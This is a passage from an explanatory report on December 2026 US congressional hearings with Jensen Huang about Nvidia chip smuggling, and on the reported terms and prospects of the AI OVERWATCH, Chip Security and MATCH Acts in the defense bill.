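The administration also tightened its own rules. The BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, a week after Huang resigned. Officials must have started writing such a detailed rule well before then, so the scandal could have affected its timing at most. Nvidia's change of position is easier to connect with the scandal. On 30 November, two months after reports that it was lobbying to remove or soften chip provisions, the company asked Congress for a law authorizing the new remote access rules. That law would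 mainly restrict what Nvidia's customers could rent out and would not affect the company's own sales of H200s to China.

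## December 2026: the hearings, the last approval and the terms of the package

On 1 December 2026, the day after Nvidia asked Congress for a law on remote access, House lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang in the first of two long sessions. Two days later, shortly before a Senate hearing with Huang, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act received the last approval they needed to join the defense bill. *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*, a 4 December article in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, reported that the three bills had changed only slightly. The negotiators had not yet released the text, so the terms were known only from news reports, and the final wording could still differ.

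### Huang's testimony on smuggling

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House China committee interviewed Huang together, according to Marketplace. Their chairs, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, both wanted chip limits in the defense bill. The closed-door interview lasted more than 11 hours, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). It frustrated the lawmakers, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave contradictory testimony the next day, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

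Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He told its chair, Tim Scott, that he believed, to his regret, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had long denied this, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called it his first public acknowledgment. Nvidia sells chips to manufacturers, which build them into computers for data centers and cloud companies, and Huang said the smuggled ones came "from our customers' customers' customer".

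According to NPR, Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Yet in May 2025 he said publicly that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list the following month, after Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. An investigation is not proof, and Huang told senators that Nvidia still had no proof against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. But Huang had little basis for such a sweeping denial when he knew the government was investigating a large customer.

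Huang also described how the inspections failed. Computers often sat in boxes at a data center for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and Huang said Nvidia eventually got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". This matters for the Chip Security Act because a boxed chip has no power, so it cannot answer the timed messages that would reveal its location, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software cannot detect it. If a smuggler moved the boxes to China unopened, electronic tracking would miss the move at least until somebody asked why the chips had never come online, and an inspector would have to count the boxes to catch it sooner.

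In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence as one of Nvidia's answers to smuggling but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". According to Mollman and Feldman, he also warned that some customers and countries might refuse the software. That is an argument for a law, because if only Nvidia demands tracking, a reluctant customer can buy from AMD. A rule for every American exporter would remove that option, though the customer could still turn to Huawei if Huawei had enough chips to sell.

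Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, possibly to users tied to China's military. Huang replied that those users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem. He had a point, because Nvidia often doesn't know who is paying for the computing time. The data center's operator does, so rules on remote access need to apply to the operator to work well.

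### Which controls Huang supported

Huang's written testimony said that "America should always have access to the most advanced chips first", a principle in line with the position of the GAIN AI Act's sponsors. He added that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. He endorsed the aim of tighter controls but did not name or commit to any of the pending bills.

Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked Huang why he supported selling some chips to China despite the threat he acknowledged. He repeated his position that older American technology should compete abroad if the government allowed it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable". The reported package is closer to Huang's position than to Britt's, because it would temporarily ban Blackwells but still let the Commerce Department license the older H200.

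Jim Banks, who had sponsored GAIN, challenged Huang on the principle. He reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight that bill, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) includes the exchange in a summary that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Banks also said that Huang had called the bill harmful to the United States. Huang replied that he did not know the bill's details and did not remember the remark, which he had made to reporters in Washington exactly one year earlier.

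Banks's figure of $5 million is higher than the $3.5 million that investingLive reported in November 2025, but the year had several weeks left at that point. If either figure is Nvidia's total spending on lobbying, only part of it went toward fighting GAIN.

The chip industry's main complaint about GAIN was that companies would have to sign a certificate about their order backlogs that they could not truthfully sign. A company could reasonably object to that and still believe that Americans should come first. Huang did not make that argument, and by saying that he did not know the details, he made it harder to believe that they were his reason for opposing the bill.

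### Tim Scott signs off

الاقتصادية, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the final defense package, leaving Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, separately reported that Scott had signaled his backing for the first time. The evidence for the leaders' agreement is thinner, though Speaker Mike Johnson had endorsed limits on China's access to chips three weeks earlier.

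As chair of the Banking Committee, which had jurisdiction, Scott could have delayed the package by not answering, and leaders needed the defense bill to move quickly in the last weeks of the session. His consent also removed a weakness that GAIN had in 2025, when its sponsors bypassed the committee. The chip measures got their final clearance on 3 December 2026, exactly a year after Bloomberg reported that GAIN was out of the defense bill.

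Refusing would have been uncomfortable for Scott by then. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the lead sponsors of AI OVERWATCH, sit on the Banking Committee, as do Kim and Pete Ricketts, who were sponsoring the MATCH Act. Scott was also about to open a televised hearing on how American chips reach China, and senators could have used it to question him if he had still been blocking the bills.

Scott did not mention the bills in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He complained of smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and "remote access workarounds". He also asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", which is close to the case for having Congress review export licenses. He said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed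 shut", but the package he had just approved would not block exports of H200s there.

### The reported terms

The table compares the bills as introduced, the July versions and the terms news outlets had reported by 4 December. The July column includes Bill Huizenga's House amendment from late June, the last detailed version of the Chip Security Act before the Senate assembled its package.

| Provision | As introduced | Summer 2026 | Reported by 4 December |
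|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell sales to China | No ban in Mast's House bill; a ban with no end date in the Senate bill | Banned "for 18 months" | Banned for at least 18 months |
| Other advanced chips | House: 30 days' notice and a fast vote to block a license. Senate: notice only | The Commerce Department certifies each sale to Congress | Congress has 30 days to block a license |
| Remote access | No separate provision | Commerce certifies that a sale does not help unauthorized users | Provisions to stop Chinese AI companies using advanced chips in overseas data centers |
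| Chip tracking | Location verification within 180 days | Electronic checks, audits or attestations within one year | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| Time for allies to match US equipment controls | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 days | Unclear | 150 days; any extension unclear |
| Servicing restricted machines in China | License required, with a policy of refusal | Unclear, though sponsors had softened the rule in April | US permission required, with no outright ban |

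### The ban and the review of other chips

Banks's July summary could have meant either that the Blackwell ban would expire after 18 months or that officials would have to wait that long before relaxing it. The later wording, a ban of "at least" 18 months, fits the second reading better. Under that reading, Blackwell sales would stay illegal until the administration acted, even if that took years.

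It is still unclear when the 18 months would begin. If they began when the president signed the bill, and he signed on 18 December, officials could first relax the ban in June 2028, seven months before Trump leaves office. If they began only after the government delivered its AI strategy to Congress, the date would be later, possibly after Trump leaves office. Blackwell would also be an older chip by mid-2028, since Nvidia already sells a more advanced generation, Vera Rubin. Huang's argument for exporting older technology would then apply to Blackwell as it now applies to the H200.

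It is also unclear what Congress could do in its 30-day window. Faisal says Congress could block a license during that time, but this could mean passing a joint resolution, with or without fast procedures, or it could refer only to the notice period in the Senate bill.

The choice would affect whether senators have to take a public position. If a resolution could reach the Senate floor without the majority leader's help, they would have to vote on selling chips to a named Chinese company, which neither of the 2025 defense bill votes required. The choice would probably not decide whether a particular shipment goes ahead, since a determined president could delay until time ran out either way.

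Mast's original bill would have required review of sales of any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). If the final text keeps that threshold, Congress would hear about sales of chips much less capable than the H200, including some that now attract little attention. It is also unclear from the reports whether the package keeps the faster export route for American companies that equip their own data centers abroad, or the temporary cancellation of existing licenses.

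### Remote access joins the package

The reported package includes three of the four bills lawmakers were pressing for in November. It omits the Remote Access Security Act, but the negotiators covered part of that bill's subject in AI OVERWATCH, with language backed by Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. This goes further than the July version, which would only have made the Commerce Department consider remote users when it approved a sale.

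The new language could still be narrower than the missing bill, which would also have covered rented chips in the United States. Both Al-Eqtisadiah and Faisal say the AI OVERWATCH provisions deal with data centers abroad. If the final text covers only overseas data centers, a customer that a Malaysian operator must turn away could try to rent from an American one, subject to whatever rules Commerce can enforce with its existing powers.

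Even the narrower version would make the Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips harder to undo, if the statute requires such controls rather than just allowing them. Nvidia is unlikely to resist much, since it had asked for a law on the subject days earlier. Operators in Southeast Asia whose business depends on Chinese tenants have more to lose.

### Tracking, or counting boxes

According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would have Commerce require companies that send advanced AI chips abroad to either track the chips' location or monitor inventories. Megaspeed's boxes show why monitoring inventories is useful. An auditor with a list of serial numbers can find out that a sealed box is missing, while location software works only once somebody plugs the computer in. The two methods would work best together, but the reported terms seem to let Commerce require only one.

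Huizenga's June amendment had already allowed audits, so the December negotiators probably did not invent this flexibility. Warren's summary of the package, that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", was much stricter than the reported terms. Under those terms, the requirement would apply only to advanced AI chips, and a company could perhaps comply without tagging any.

Nvidia and other members of an industry group objected that tracking technology was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia later imposed tracking on some of its customers.

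### What toolmakers gained

The clearest concession went to ASML and other makers of chipmaking equipment. Under the reported terms, they would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, which an earlier version would have banned outright. Al-Eqtisadiah called the changes to the MATCH Act a limited gain for equipment makers.

The bill as introduced in April already required a license for servicing, but it also required officials to refuse that license, which had much the same effect as a ban. The reported change is therefore probably to the refusal requirement. If the final text drops that requirement, the administration could review requests case by case.

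If the lithography machine at the SMIC factory in Shanghai needed a new laser, ASML could apply for a license under the April bill but would almost certainly not get one. The machine would stand idle until SMIC found another way to repair it. Under the December terms, ASML would wait up to 90 days for a decision if officials followed the normal timetable, and they might approve the repair. A machine SMIC could not count on would be bad for a factory that runs around the clock, but much better than no machine.

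The weaker rule gives the administration more bargaining power. It could approve repairs at factories that make older chips and refuse them at the most advanced ones. It could also approve repairs in exchange for a trade concession from Beijing, which the sponsors wanted to prevent. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA might be unhappy too, because much of the unequal treatment they complain about will continue if ASML gets permission to service factories where American companies cannot work.

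Allied governments gained less than the companies did. The bill would require talks with key allies before the administration had to impose controls on foreign companies, but the original bill also allowed time for diplomacy. If the president signed on 18 December, the 150 days would end on 17 May 2027. The Dutch government mainly objects that Washington would be deciding what a Dutch company may do with Dutch machines. A requirement to ask Washington's permission does not address that objection.

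The important detail for The Hague is what happens if the talks fail. As of 4 December, it was unclear whether the bill's negotiators had chosen the House wording, which would then impose controls almost automatically, or the Senate wording, which would let a friendly administration continue the talks.

Nvidia's lobbying achieved less. In September it wanted the White House to get the chip provisions removed or softened. By December all three bills were still in the package with slight changes, and AI OVERWATCH now covered remote access more directly. The 18-month period was probably the most valuable concession to the company, but it dates from July.

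### Trump's position

Trump has said repeatedly that China should not be able to buy Blackwell or Vera Rubin chips, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. On 3 December, White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton told Newsweek that America's most advanced chips must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies", and that this policy was not new. Mollman and Feldman quoted the statement in their account of the hearing. The statement is consistent with the Blackwell ban but doesn't commit Trump to signing a law that takes the decision away from him.

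The package would still be easier for him to accept than GAIN was. It would write into law a ban he says he favors and keep H200 sales, which he personally approved, legal but subject to review. Officials would probably regain some discretion over Blackwells after 18 months. The MATCH Act would be harder for the White House to accept, because it could force a dispute with the Netherlands and Japan on a fixed date, regardless of what else the administration wanted from them at the time.

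Trump's friendship with Huang gives him a reason to oppose the chip measures, but perhaps not a strong one. Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence from Nvidia. He also acknowledged donating $25 million toward the new White House ballroom, AP reported. The donation would make any late favor to Nvidia look worse. Trump has said he wanted Huang back partly because he was concerned about a falling stock market. The chip measures may not worry him in the same way, because Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China.

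The White House and other parts of the administration usually press for last changes while the two chambers reconcile their bills. In 2025 officials used that period to get GAIN dropped. Most of the period had passed by the time Scott signed off, and the people familiar with the talks reported only slight changes. The White House could still try to stop the package until the text was released, but it may have decided that it could accept the package or that it could not stop it.

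### What Nvidia and ASML could lose

Nvidia forecast no revenue from China, but it sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips there in the three months through October, a rate of $9.6 billion a year. During Huang's absence, the company told investors that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, the most advanced chips it could legally send to China.

The Blackwell ban would not cost Nvidia any current legal sales, because officials already refuse those licenses by default. Nvidia would lose the possibility that Trump changes his mind, as he did on the H20 and the H200. That possibility may be worth more than the $9.6 billion, since Chinese companies want Blackwells badly enough to rent them abroad, but Beijing could still limit purchases. The review of other chips would threaten existing revenue only if it covered the products behind the $2.4 billion.

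ASML still expects China to provide about a fifth of its 2026 revenue, or a little over €9 billion at its recent pace. That is similar to Nvidia's recent Chinese sales, but ASML, unlike Nvidia, has told its investors to expect the money. The softer servicing rule could preserve part of this revenue, but ASML would still lose sales of new immersion machines if the Dutch government matched the American controls or Washington imposed its own.

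The figures help explain why Nvidia and ASML behaved so differently in early December. Nvidia, which had already excluded China from its forecasts, was promising to cooperate and asking for a law on rented chips. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, was sending its prime minister to appeal to Congress.

### How the measures could still fail

As of 4 December, neither chamber had voted on the final package. Negotiators could still change it before its release, and an unresolved dispute over an unrelated issue, such as the war in Iran, could hold up the whole bill. After the release, opponents of the chip provisions would normally have to defeat or delay the whole bill.

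The House passed its own bill by only four votes in July, so a veto-proof majority looks harder to reach there than in the Senate. Final versions tend to get more votes, because negotiators remove the provisions that one party cannot accept. In 2025 the final act got 81 more House votes than the chamber's own bill had. The same gain in 2026 would produce 297 votes, 11 more than an override would need with July's turnout. This is a rough guide, but it suggests that a veto-proof vote is possible.

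In the Senate, Republicans still need at least seven Democrats to vote to end debate. Democrats blocked the defense bill in July over Iran, but the chip measures now give them a strong reason to let it pass, although they could try for a tougher chip bill in January.

Trump could also block the bill with a pocket veto. A bill that the president neither signs nor vetoes within ten days becomes law if Congress is still in session, but it dies if Congress has adjourned and cannot receive a veto, and Congress cannot override that decision. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so the defense bill would have to reach Trump by 22 December for the ten days to end before the current Congress does.

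Even that would leave almost no time for an override. Suppose the Senate again held its final vote on 17 December, as it did in 2025, and the bill reached Trump the next day. He could wait until 30 December to veto it, leaving both chambers until 3 January to override him by two-thirds votes, over the New Year holiday. Congress took nine days to override his veto in December 2020. Congressional leaders would be safer sending him the bill by the middle of the month.

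If the measures become law, much of their effect will depend on how the Commerce Department reviews the servicing requests and writes the tracking rules. The Banking Committee wants to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the department's handling of Nvidia's exports, and it has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. If the Senate follows its 2025 timetable, it would take its final vote on the defense bill the same day.
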